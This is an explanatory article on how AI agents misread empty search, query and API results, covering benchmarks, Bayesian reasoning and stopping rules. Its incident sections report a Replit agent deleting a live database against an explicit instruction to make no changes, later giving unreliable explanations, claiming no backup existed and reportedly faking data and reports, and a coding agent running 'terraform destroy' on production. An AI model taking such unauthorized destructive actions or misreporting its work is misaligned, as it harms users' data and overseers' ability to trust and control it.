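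The other vendor, which lists cars for sale, described its condition filter as "used or new", but the filter also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" all 23 times and received 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind. The three-call test can't detect this error, because "used" is a valid value and the server applied it correctly.

The agent experiments covered only three vendors, compared with 27 in the tests of altered values. All the live tests used APIs available through Monid for at most two cents per call, so the APIs aren't a random sample of commercial ones. The authors are affiliated with Monid's operator. They point out that their findings are unflattering to Monid's vendors rather than favorable to Monid, but a study that shows the value of a validating intermediary supports what Monid offers. They released their data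 with an identifier for every call, which should make the results easier to check.

### Filters that an API ignores

Dip and colleagues found the same problem in public research APIs that they called directly. They sent 15 APIs a correct query, the same query without its filter, and versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten of the APIs accepted at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success status. The other five returned an error. Some of the wrong counts were enormous:

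| API | Correct count | Count with a misnamed filter |
|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (bioactive molecules) | 4,225 | 2,921,148 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 666 | 55,460 |
| Europe PMC (biomedical papers) | 15,436 | 291,095 |
| GitHub search | 17,225 | 55,661 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 11,212 | 18,185 |

An agent might question a count that is 691 times too large, as ChEMBL's was, but probably not the one from iNaturalist.

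A typo in the value of a filter, such as a bad year, had less predictable effects. Of the 14 APIs the researchers could test, six returned an error. Five applied the value as written, which usually matched nothing, and three ignored the filter. The same typo can therefore give an agent an error message, an empty result or a plausible but wrong number, depending on the API.

Dip and colleagues measured the effect on agents by giving models documentation for nine of these APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. Seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs, and three GPT-5.6 models did so in 57.8%. With the right documentation, the open-weight models were correct 92.1% of the time and the GPT-5.6 models were correct every time, so the tasks weren't hard.

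Having the harness reject any parameter missing from the API's published list prevented most of these errors, and the open-weight models' rate of wrong answers fell to 21.0%. But the check can't catch a bad value in a valid parameter. When the documentation for iNaturalist gave the wrong date format, every answer was wrong even with the check in place.

Another check, which the researchers call a value swap, repeats the query with a different value in the same filter. If the count doesn't change, the API has probably ignored the filter. The check caught 26 of 28 misnamed filters. In the date experiment, a harness that used the value swap cut wrong answers to 20.0%, mostly because the agents then declined to give a count.

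### Empty results in text-to-SQL

An agent that writes its own database queries can make more kinds of mistake than one that fills in an API's parameters. Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks*, describe one at Amazon. They tested an agent that answers questions about demand forecasts by turning them into SQL. The database divides its product data by the last character of the product ID, and the agent tried to extract that character with this condition:

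```sql
WHERE partition_key = UPPER(SUBSTR('SKU12345XYZ', -1))
```

In some versions of SQL, −1 means the last character, which here would be Z. In this version, it produced an empty string without an error, so the query matched zero rows and the agent reported "no data found".

The mistake affected every product query that the agent wrote this way. Manual spot checks had missed it because the SQL was syntactically valid, and the existing test questions asked about whole product categories or used fixed product IDs. The researchers discovered it only when an evaluation program generated new questions, six of which triggered the error.

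A SQL query that matches no rows can still return a row. `COUNT` returns a row containing 0, and `SUM` returns one containing null. *LLMSQL* (2025), a revision of the text-to-SQL dataset WikiSQL, describes a query that should have returned a total attendance of 23,849. The query contained "twins" but the table contained "Twins", so the sum was null, and a count with the same condition gave 0. An agent that checked only for empty lists would accept that 0 as a finding. About 10% of WikiSQL's queries (8,030) matched no rows.

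Mismatched terms were also the main problem in *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a study of agents that query health records. In 51.9% of the consistent failures, the agent didn't find all the relevant terms in the database. The analysis covered two models from 2025, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may do better.

Text-to-SQL agents do have an advantage over the models in Li's experiments, because they can look inside the database. The prompt in *Iteration Without Elaboration* (2026) tells the agent to check which values a column contains before filtering on it. In the Harbour Foods case, one short query would have been enough:

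```sql
SELECT DISTINCT status FROM invoices;
```

This would return "open" and "paid", and the agent would know not to search for "unpaid".

Other systems investigate after a query comes back empty. *MCI-SQL* (2026) treats an empty list or a count of zero as a sign that the filters are too strict or that the query combines tables incorrectly. It has the model check data formats, exact text matches and the columns that link the tables. *SDE-SQL* (2025) has the model write small probe queries to find the condition that caused the empty result. For Harbour Foods, one probe might search for the customer's invoices with any status and another for "unpaid" invoices from any customer. The first would find records and the second would find none, so the agent should suspect the word "unpaid". The corrected query must keep every condition the user asked for, so the agent can't simply drop the status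 filter.

A system can distrust empty results too much. *Memo-SQL* (2026) reports that a competing system generates several queries, votes on their results and discards any query that returns nothing. *Memo-SQL* objects that a correct query often returns nothing, for instance when a user asks for the biggest spenders on a newly launched service.

The hospital benchmark supports this objection. For about 24% of its questions, the correct answer is empty, and Lee and colleagues kept these questions because benchmarks often assume that an answer exists. In three agent designs that allowed only one round of retrieval, o4-mini answered between 23% and 55% of them correctly. An agent told to keep changing its query until something came back could do even worse, because it might eventually find records that answer a different question.

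### Empty results in code search

A coding agent's file search may not cover every file. The search tool in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) looks only at non-hidden files when it searches a folder. On Linux and macOS, files and folders whose names begin with a dot are hidden, and projects on GitHub usually keep their automation settings in a folder called `.github`. An agent that searched the project for one of those settings would get no matches, even though the project contains it. The tool's description mentions this limit, so the agent could allow for it.

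Agents can also turn an error into an empty result. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to fix how a program counts authenticated connections. It searched for the relevant code with `grep`, the standard text-search command, using an option that limits the search to certain files. The machine's version of `grep` didn't support that option and printed an error. The agent then added `2>/dev/null` to its commands, which discards error messages, and kept using the same option.

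Eight searches in a row returned nothing, and after 20 turns the agent still hadn't found the code. A second model reviewing the agent's work recognized that the empty results came from the suppressed error and suggested `git grep`. The first `git grep` search found the code, and the agent completed the task. Without the reviewer, it had failed in all three attempts.

Mei and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a successful correction, so it doesn't show how often agents hide errors from themselves. The mistake was avoidable because `grep` also returns an exit code, normally 1 when nothing matches and 2 when an error occurs. Discarding the error message doesn't change that code, so the model could have distinguished a failed search from one that found nothing if the harness had passed it the code.

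## Concluding that something does not exist

After eight empty `grep` searches, the coding agent in Mei and colleagues' example could have concluded that the program had no code for counting authenticated connections. An agent needs several further premises to get from an empty result to a conclusion like that. For Harbour Foods, the full argument would be:

1. The query ran and returned no records.
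2. If the database held an unpaid invoice for Harbour Foods, the query would have returned it.
3. So the database holds no such invoice.
4. If Harbour Foods owed money, the database would hold an unpaid invoice for it.
5. So Harbour Foods owes nothing.

The tool result supports only line 1, and not even that if a wrapper turned a timeout into an empty list. Line 2 is false if the agent used the wrong search term or lacks permission to see the invoices. Line 4 is false if the Leeds office keeps its invoices in a spreadsheet, or if clerks enter them a week late.

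### Three statements of absence

Lines 1, 3 and 5 correspond to three statements that an agent might make to the user. Each needs the evidence for the ones above it and something more:

| Statement | For Harbour Foods | Additional evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "My query returned nothing" | "I searched for invoices with the status 'unpaid' and found none" | A response that doesn't hide an error |
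| "This source holds nothing" | "The database has no unpaid invoices for Harbour Foods" | The database's own terms and spellings, access to every relevant record, and every page of results |
| "No such thing exists" | "Harbour Foods owes nothing" | A reason to think that the database includes every debt and is up to date |

An agent can support the middle statement by running the same query for a customer known to have an unpaid invoice. If the query returns that invoice, the status filter works, although the agent may still have misspelled "Harbour".

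People also confuse these statements. In the forum post *Confusion over Replit databases and the DB tool*, a user had asked Replit's coding agent to build an app with a database but couldn't find the database in Replit's database panel. The agent replied that the database existed and was working, but that the panel probably listed only databases created there. If the agent was right, the panel was empty even though the database existed.

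### The closed-world assumption

In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalized the step from "this source holds nothing" to "no such thing exists". Under his closed-world assumption, any basic fact that does not follow from the database is false. Airline passengers rely on this assumption when they read a timetable. If it lists no Sunday flight from Leeds to Oslo, they conclude that there isn't one, because the airline lists all its flights.

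The assumption is sound for a register that somebody keeps complete, such as that timetable or a company's list of its employees, but not for the web, where nobody is responsible for recording everything and a search engine indexes only some of what people have written. The alternative, the open-world assumption, treats a missing fact as unknown. A single source may need both assumptions. A shop's catalog, for example, may list all the shop's own products but only a few of its competitors'.

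Some programming languages have a related rule, negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if an attempt to prove it fails. This program in Prolog, a language based on logic, has one customer, one invoice and a rule for deciding who owes nothing:

```prolog
customer(harbour_foods).
invoice(a101, harbour_foods, open).

owes_nothing(C) :- customer(C), \+ invoice(_, C, unpaid).
```

In Prolog, `\+` means "cannot be proved". If a user asks whether Harbour Foods owes nothing, Prolog returns `true` because it finds no invoice with the status `unpaid`. This is the same mistake the agent made when it searched for the wrong word.

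Prolog at least tries every relevant fact and rule before it treats a proof as failed, and if the search never ends, it never answers. An agent that runs out of turns after three queries hasn't searched exhaustively, but it may still tell the user that there is nothing to find.

Databases also usually assume that different names refer to different things. If the company files Harbour Foods' invoices under the name of its parent company, a search for "Harbour Foods" finds nothing even though the database is complete. The problem is worse in research, where two papers may describe the same method in different words.

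A single new record can also overturn a conclusion based on the closed-world assumption. This matters when an agent keeps notes or a harness summarizes old messages. A note saying "Harbour Foods owes nothing" may be false by the next morning, but "a search on 3 November found no open invoices" will still be true.

### How much an empty result should change a belief

Logic textbooks treat "nobody has shown that it exists, so it doesn't" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Philosophers have defended a more careful version. Douglas Walton argued that the inference can be reasonable when we would expect to know about the thing if it existed. Elliott Sober compared how probable the lack of evidence would be if the thing existed with how probable it would be if it didn't. The physicist Arthur Eddington had earlier described a search that fails this test. A scientist who fishes with a two-inch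 mesh concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches, but the net would have let smaller ones through.

Sober's comparison leads to a simple formula. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the thing exists, and let m be the chance that the query misses it if it does. Assume also that the query never returns a false match, so that it is certain to come back empty if the thing doesn't exist. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the thing exists after an empty result is

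P(exists | empty) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

| Probability before the search | After an empty result, m = 0.1 | m = 0.6 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 98% | 99% |
| 90% | 47% | 84% | 90% |
| 50% | 9% | 38% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 6% | 10% |

If an agent put the probability that Harbour Foods had an unpaid invoice at 90%, it should still put it at just under 50% after a good search finds nothing. If a poor search (m = 0.6) finds nothing, it should still put it at 84%. An empty result is always some evidence of absence if m is below 1 and the agent wasn't already certain, but it may be very weak.

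Li and colleagues advise developers that an empty result from a filtered query "is not evidence of absence". That was almost true of their department filter, where m was close to 1 because the models got the filter wrong every time. For the two filters whose accepted terms appeared in full, m was only about 0.05.

Even a search that good would not have justified some of the denials in that study. An agent that was 99.9% sure that US companies employ engineers should still be 98% sure after an empty result with m = 0.05. Yet one model reported that none existed in nine of its ten misleading runs, and several of its answers were just the character 0. Another model ignored the empty results and answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies. The tool results did not support that figure, but it suggests that the model's background knowledge was enough to cast doubt on a zero.

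**Repeated searches.** A second search helps only if it could succeed where the first one failed. If two searches each miss an existing invoice with probability m = 0.6 and fail independently, both miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the probability that the invoice exists falls from 84% to 76%. Getting that probability below 5% would take 11 such searches, or three with m = 0.1. If the second search fails for the same reason as the first, the probability stays at 84%.

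Most real searches fall between these two cases. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the database uses a term the agent will never guess, and that otherwise each search has a 20% chance of missing the invoice. The first search still has m = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. But no matter how many times the agent searches, the chance that every search misses the invoice never falls below 50%, so the probability that the invoice exists never falls below 82%. The failed synonym retries in Li and colleagues' experiment were of this kind.

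An agent rarely knows p or m. It can learn something about m by searching for records it knows exist. A later section covers methods for estimating how many items a search has missed.

How sure the agent needs to be also depends on what it does next. Suppose it is 97% sure that a database is empty, and any data in it would cost $100,000 to replace. Overwriting the database then has an expected cost of $3,000, while another query costs almost nothing.

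### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app to test Replit's agent when the agent deleted the app's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted to "panicking in response to empty queries".

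Screenshots that Lemkin published contain more of the agent's explanation. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent wrote that it ran the command `npm run db:push` without permission "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". (Scripts with this name usually change a database's structure to match the app's code, which can delete data.)

The evidence for the different parts of this story varies:

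| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the production database | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it |
| Development and production used the same database | Lemkin's company reported it, and Replit then began to separate the two |
| The agent ran `npm run db:push` | The agent's own statement, in Lemkin's screenshots |
| The database looked empty before the command | The agent's own statement |
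| The agent acted because the database looked empty | The agent's own statement |

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that the agent gave these explanations afterward, in reply to Lemkin's questions. A language model can produce a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it. The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't publish the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Without these, outsiders can't rule out that an earlier command had already emptied the database, that a query failed, or that the empty queries never happened. According to Gil in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, Masad promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened.

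There are other reasons to doubt the agent's account. In TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complains that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports even before the deletion. He later told Fortune that relying on what the agent said about the deletion had been a mistake.

The same incident includes a better-documented false claim that something didn't exist. The agent told Lemkin that the database couldn't be restored and, according to heise, that there were no automatic backups. But there was a backup, and Lemkin recovered the data. Masad said the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation. It may therefore have reported that no backup existed when it only lacked information about one, though this too is a guess about its reasoning. The Stack points out that Replit's public quick-start guide did describe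 a rollback feature that covered database changes.

Replit mainly changed what the agent can access. SaaStr reports that the new system gives each app separate development and production databases and restricts the agent to the development one by default. This reduces the damage an agent can do if it wrongly concludes that a database is empty. Replit's documentation also explains how to check which database an app uses, which is worth doing before deciding that the data is gone.

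### The missing Terraform state file

The second incident has a much clearer sequence of events. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course provider DataTalks.Club, described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in the newsletter alexeyondata. In February 2026, he was using Claude Code with a program called Terraform to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

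Terraform creates and deletes cloud infrastructure, such as servers and databases. It lists what it manages in a state file, and plans to create anything that the user's configuration requires but the list doesn't contain. In effect, it applies the closed-world assumption to this file. To save a few dollars a month, Grigorev had added the new website to the configuration that already managed the course platform. Claude had advised against this.

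The incident then unfolded in four steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create all of it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
2. Grigorev told Claude to find and delete only the duplicates, using Amazon's command-line tool.
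3. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.
4. Claude announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev didn't stop it. The command deleted the platform's database, servers and network.

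Two separate errors led to the deletion. First, the missing state file made existing infrastructure look absent, which led to unwanted duplicates. The deletion happened later, after the old file was restored and Terraform had a record of the production system. The mistake then was assuming that the file listed only duplicates. Fortune (2026) correctly traced the trouble to a setup mistake on a new laptop, but it merged the two errors by saying that this mistake confused the software about what was "real" and safe to delete.

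Grigorev's account is also better evidence than the Replit agent's. The list of planned resources and the file on the old computer both supported Claude's explanation that Terraform was operating as if nothing existed. Claude gave its reason for running `terraform destroy` before running it, rather than when questioned afterward. AWS confirmed that it had received a request to delete everything. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, adds that Claude Code was in a mode that skips requests for permission.

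Grigorev was more careful the next time something seemed to be missing. The AWS console listed no backups of the database, but its event log recorded one from 2 a.m. that day. Grigorev didn't know whether the backup was gone or just hidden, so he asked AWS support, which found a copy that customers couldn't see. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

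### Research ideas that only look new

Systems that automate research usually check whether their ideas are new, typically by searching a database of papers and asking a language model whether any result is too similar. If the search turns up no match, the system may spend money on experiments that somebody has already done.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested whether ideas from such systems were new. In earlier evaluations, experts had scored ideas for novelty without suspecting plagiarism. Gupta and Pruthi told experts to assume that each document was plagiarized and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 AI-generated research documents and found plagiarism in several that other researchers had presented as showpieces. *AgentRxiv* (2025) reports a plagiarism rate of up to 24% in that study. The instructions probably made some experts too quick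 to see copying, but they also made the experts search harder, and so less likely to miss an earlier paper.

Automated tools were much worse at finding the sources. Gupta and Pruthi tried several, including the commercial plagiarism service Turnitin, and judged them inadequate. This weakens the evidence for novelty in *AgentRxiv*, which describes a system where research agents share their papers. *AgentRxiv* reports that three plagiarism detectors found no matches for the abstracts of the agents' best papers. But if all three detectors look for shared wording, they will all miss an idea that an agent has rephrased. The paper calls this check a first-pass measure and acknowledges that novelty is hard to confirm.

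Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured how often novelty checks recognize a disguised copy. They had a language model rewrite 95 published papers as 380 new-looking proposals, with up to four levels of disguise. Each check compared a proposal with a list of up to 20 papers, either with or without the original. The researchers also tested the checks on 400 AI-generated ideas that were not in the papers available at the time but that researchers later realized at least in part. These are the results for four of the seven existing checks and for ClaimNov, which Liu and colleagues built themselves:

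| Check | Copies rejected, original in the list | Copies rejected, original removed | Later-realized ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si et al. | 380 of 380 | 359 of 380 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |
| ARC (compares wording) | 85 of 380 | 0 of 380 | 0.0% |

Two of these checks rejected every copy, but they also rejected at least half of the ideas that researchers later carried out. A system can't solve the problem just by applying stricter checks, because it would also reject good ideas.

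Liu and colleagues scored "new" as the correct answer for a proposal when the original was missing from the list. ClaimNov gave that answer for 362 of the 380 copies. The list held no earlier version of these ideas, but all 362 were in published papers. A research agent that used the same evidence to tell its user "this idea is new" would be wrong in all 362 cases.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well these systems search the literature, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In real use, a system has to find the original paper before it can recognize a match. CoI-Agent missed only 12 of the 380 copies (3%) when the original was in the list. If its literature search found the original half the time, it would miss about 52%. Suppose that 24% of a system's ideas were copies, the highest estimate in Gupta and Pruthi's study. An idea for which CoI-Agent reported "no match"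 would then have about a 1% chance of being a copy with the original in the list, but about a 14% chance with a search that found the original half the time.

The disguises may also have been easier to detect than real cases, since the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the disguised proposals and judged them.

### Functions that already exist

A coding agent that doesn't find a suitable function in a project may write its own version. The new function usually works, so the mistake may go unnoticed until a programmer fixes a bug in one copy and not the other.

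*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 75 projects based on five Python libraries. Each project had five stages. At each stage, a new agent session received a description of the required behavior and had to add to the code from previous sessions. The description never named the library functions that would help. A reference solution used some of these functions, so the researchers could check whether the agent read them and whether it called them.

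The study covered four models in two harnesses, for 3,000 stages in total. On average, agents read 83.6% of the relevant library functions at the first stage and 35.4% at the fifth. A function counted as read if the agent read even one line of it. The share of projects containing duplicated logic rose from 13.8% at the first stage to 50.8% by the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

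Agents duplicate functions partly because they don't find them and conclude that they don't exist, but they also rewrite functions they have just read. The agents also had functions from their own earlier stages to reuse. The instructions listed these functions, and the agents read at least 98.9% of them in every configuration, but the share they called fell from 83.9% at the second stage to 69.1% at the fifth.

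An agent that did not read a library function did not necessarily think that none existed. At the fifth stage, GPT-5.6 Terra in one harness read 38.8% of the relevant library functions but called 64.3% of them. It had apparently learned about some of them in other ways, perhaps from calls in its earlier code.

Code reviews also provide weak evidence. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study of one Python project in which agents often missed chances to reuse code. It then tests the idea that agents see less of a large project than people do. If so, reviewers should have to point agents to code outside the proposed change more often as projects grow, and this increase should be steeper than for people. The data supported this prediction only weakly, and the result depended on the choice of statistical model. Reviews of human changes also showed an increase.

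Ma and colleagues also varied what one model, Qwen3.7-plus, received about the functions from its earlier stages:

| Information about earlier functions | Earlier functions reused | Library functions read | Library functions reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| List of names and descriptions | 67.8% | 35.1% | 50.5% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | Not compared here |

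The list more than doubled the reuse of earlier functions, though it came with encouragement to reuse them and the full source code did not. But the agent opened 13.5 files per stage with the list, compared with 27.7 without it, and reused fewer of the library's functions. The list omitted the library's functions, and the agent may have relied on it as if it covered the whole project.

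## When search agents stop searching

A paginated API normally signals the end of its results, but web search doesn't. If a user asks for every clinical trial of an mRNA vaccine that began in 2024, nothing in the search results will show that the agent has found them all, so the agent has to decide when to stop. It can err by stopping while there is more to find, or by continuing to search or making something up when there is nothing to find.

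### How a research agent runs

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WideSearch*, give the example of a student who wants the minimum grades for master's programs in civil engineering at two groups of universities, the Ivy League in the United States and the Group of Eight in Australia. Each group has eight members. An agent would typically work through this request in five steps:

1. **Plan:** split the request into subquestions, perhaps one for each of the 16 universities.
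2. **Query:** send a search for one or more of them.
3. **Read:** look at the short extracts (snippets) in the search results and open some of the pages.
4. **Decide:** search again or stop.
5. **Write:** put the findings into a table or report.

According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), commercial "deep research" agents, such as OpenAI's and Google's, repeat this loop until they can write a report "with sufficient confidence". The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the process into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. None of its four stages is a check that the search is complete.

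A research agent may stop searching on its own or when it reaches a budget set by the harness, such as four searches. Systems without special training leave the decision to the model, according to *Knowing You Don't Know* (2025). Alternatively, a separate judge, usually another model, reads the evidence after each search and decides whether it is sufficient.

The same agent design can end its searches differently depending on the model. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) ran an agent that breaks a question into follow-up questions and searches for each. The agent used up its search budget on 78–88% of questions with a 3-billion-parameter model, but stopped by itself on at least 99.5% with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

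### Stopping early and failing to find

An agent stops prematurely if it ends its search while it could still have found something the answer needs. An agent can also search long enough but never find the right page, perhaps because the search engine doesn't index it. Both problems can produce the same incomplete result, such as a table that lists only 12 of 16 universities, but more searching fixes only the first.

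One way to test whether an agent stopped searching too early is to make it continue. Roh and Han used a verifier, a small trained model, to check whether the retrieved text supported every fact needed for an answer. On 511 of 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the larger agent stopped before the verifier found this support. When they forced it to continue, its accuracy on these questions rose from 16.2% to 32.3%.

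The verifier eventually found full support for 57% of the 511 questions. Accuracy rose by 26.2 percentage points on those questions and by only 2.7 points on the rest, so the agent had stopped too early on most of the first group. The problem in the second group was closer to a failure to find the evidence, although the small collection the agent searched always contained the necessary sentences. The agent may have used the wrong queries, or the verifier may have failed to recognize the evidence.

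Forcing the agent to use its whole budget worked almost as well (31.1%), so most of the gain came from searching longer, not from stopping at the right moment.

### Why agents stop early

The first search usually finds something relevant. Roh and Han tested a loose rule that stopped searching as soon as the evidence supported any one of the necessary facts. It ended the search after the first round on 77% of HotpotQA questions, although these questions need at least two facts. An agent that stops searching once it has found a good page would behave in much the same way.

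**Snippets instead of pages.** In Wong and colleagues' tests, agents based on seven models made 3 to 22 searches per task on average but opened only one to six pages. People doing the same kind of task consulted 44 pages on average, some of them to double-check facts. Unless one page covers the whole table, an agent that opens two pages for 16 universities must take most of its figures from snippets or memory, or leave them out. A snippet may give the university's general entry requirement rather than the one for civil engineering.

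**Missing subquestions.** Wong and colleagues also read the agents' reasoning and found that they often failed to break a request into a full set of subquestions. If the plan for the student's request covers only the American universities, the agent can complete every step and still miss half the answer.

The same review found agents that gave up after an unsuccessful search without trying another approach. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data for a question about airports. It couldn't open the file, so it stopped. Google's research agent found the same data, went on to other sources, and got part of the answer.

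Limited context and money may also lead an agent to stop searching. If each of those 44 pages took 10,000 tokens, they would total 440,000, more than twice the context window of many models. The harness would have to summarize earlier pages, and the agent might lose track of which universities it had covered. Neither study measured how often agents lose track this way.

A limit on searches can be reasonable for one kind of question and far too low for another. Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, measured how accurately a model answered 200 HotpotQA questions after a fixed number of searches:

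| Searches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 18.5% | 34.0% | 43.0% | 46.0% | 47.0% |

The fourth search added only one percentage point, so a developer might sensibly limit an agent to three. But an agent with that limit could not run one search for each of the 16 universities.

**Habits from short answers.** Gupta and colleagues argue that benchmarks with a single correct answer encourage agents to find one fact precisely instead of searching exhaustively. This is plausible, because an agent trained on such questions never gains anything by continuing after it has found the answer. But they did not test it by training agents on different kinds of questions. (A later section covers training rewards, including those that discourage "unknown".)

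### Benchmarks that require complete lists

A benchmark can detect missing items only if it has a complete list to compare with. Suppose that the correct answer has 16 universities. One agent stops early and lists 12, of which 11 are correct. Another lists all 16 but adds four that don't belong:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 listed, 11 correct | 92% | 69% | 79% | No |
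| 20 listed, 16 correct | 80% | 100% | 89% | No |
| 16 listed, 16 correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |

Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the agent listed. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Stopping early tends to produce high precision and low recall. Padding the list with guesses has the opposite effect, and in this example it gives a higher F1 than stopping early. Neither approach gets credit under the exact-set score.

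**WideSearch** has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and the answer to each is a table. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows. The benchmark calculates F1 for whole rows and for single cells, and counts a task as a success only if the entire table is correct.

This standard is very strict. The English tables average about 940 cells, and an agent that got each cell right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a perfect table of that size only 39% of the time. When Wong and colleagues asked ten people to complete two tasks each, with any tools and no time limit, only 20% of the tables were perfect. The success rate is therefore weak evidence of early stopping. Better evidence is that the agents' recall was well below their precision in every part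 of the benchmark, so they left out more than they wrongly included.

When WideSearch came out in 2025, the best system completed 5.1% of the tasks. That figure is now old, but *WideSeek-R1* (2026), a project that trains several agents to search in parallel, still used the same 200 tasks and main measures.

DeepSearchQA has 900 tasks in 17 fields. One task is to list all countries with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Most of the tasks are tied to a fixed date or source so that the correct answer doesn't change. DeepSearchQA reports precision, recall and F1, as well as how many answers match the correct set exactly and how many contain the whole set plus extra items.

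In Gupta and colleagues' first results, Google's research agent had an F1 of 81.9 and matched the exact set of answers on 66.1% of tasks. By July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached an F1 of 95.0, according to LLM Reference's score-tracking page, *DeepSearchQA*. Agents have clearly become much better, but an average of 95 could mean either that the model answered nearly every task perfectly or that it missed a few items in many lists, and only the exact-set score would distinguish the two.

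DeepSearchQA judges only the final answer, so it can't distinguish an agent that stopped early from one that failed to find a page, as the paper acknowledges. The label "stopping criterion failure" also covers agents that found enough but failed to filter it. In the paper's example, an agent listed all the botanists in a library's collection but didn't remove those who had held a certain professorship.

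Another benchmark, *DeepWideSearch* (2025), combines long lists with multi-step reasoning. According to *A-MapReduce* (2026), its 220 tasks extend WideSearch by adding reasoning and verification steps before the large-scale collection. The agents tested in *DeepWideSearch* succeeded on 2.39% of tasks on average, though this figure, too, dates from 2025.

### Do larger search budgets help?

Wong and colleagues compared single agents with teams in which a main agent divided the task among several others. The teams made about two to four times as many searches, and their F1 for rows rose by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of this gain may have come from the division of labor, since a team is less likely to omit the Australian universities if one agent is assigned only to them.

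Another way to use more compute is to run the whole task several times. On DeepSearchQA, Gupta and colleagues raised the share of exact answers from 67.2% with one run to 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight. If these figures count a task as solved when any run is correct, a user would still need a way to pick the correct answer.

More searching can also lead to wrong answers. In 10 of Luo's 200 questions, the model could have answered correctly at an earlier point but gave a wrong answer after searching further. In another 60, it had enough information to answer correctly and kept searching without harm. Someone who knew the right answers could have removed 131 of the 523 searches (25%) without losing any correct answers. The methods below are meant to identify those unnecessary searches when the right answers aren't known.

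### Judges that decide when to stop

HALT, Roh and Han's method, checks the evidence an agent finds against a list of the facts its answer would need. A language model writes this list before the search begins. For the question "Which film's director died earlier, *Remember the Day* or *Cast Up by the Sea*?", from one of their test sets, the list would include each film's director and the date that director died. After each search, a verifier compares the new sentences with the list. The agent stops only when it has found support for every fact.

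With the 3-billion-parameter agent, this reduced the number of search rounds by 17% on 2WikiMultihopQA (the source of the film question), 18% on HotpotQA and 2% on MuSiQue, a third set of multi-step questions. In each case, statistical tests ruled out an accuracy loss of more than two percentage points. The savings rose to 37%, 45% and 20% when the expected facts came from the benchmarks' own annotations. The savings therefore depend heavily on the quality of the checklist, and real users' questions don't come with annotations.

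HALT processes more text than it saves, because the verifier also has to read the evidence. It is still faster because the verifier reads many sentences in parallel. In a timing test on 100 questions, HALT cut the average time from 47.4 to 40.6 seconds.

Luo trained a judge for Search-R1, an open model trained with reinforcement learning to use a search engine. After each search, the judge outputs whether the evidence is sufficient and lists any gaps. The agent stops if the judge's confidence that the evidence is sufficient exceeds a threshold. On 800 test questions, the judge cut the number of searches by 3.7%, from 2,081 to 2,004, and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%.

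The judge ended the search early on 69 questions. In 27 of these (39%), the evidence at that point did not yet lead to a correct answer. Stopping early had little effect on the final answers. Six changed from right to wrong, and one from wrong to right. In the remaining cases, the agent's final answer was still correct or would have been wrong even without the early stop.

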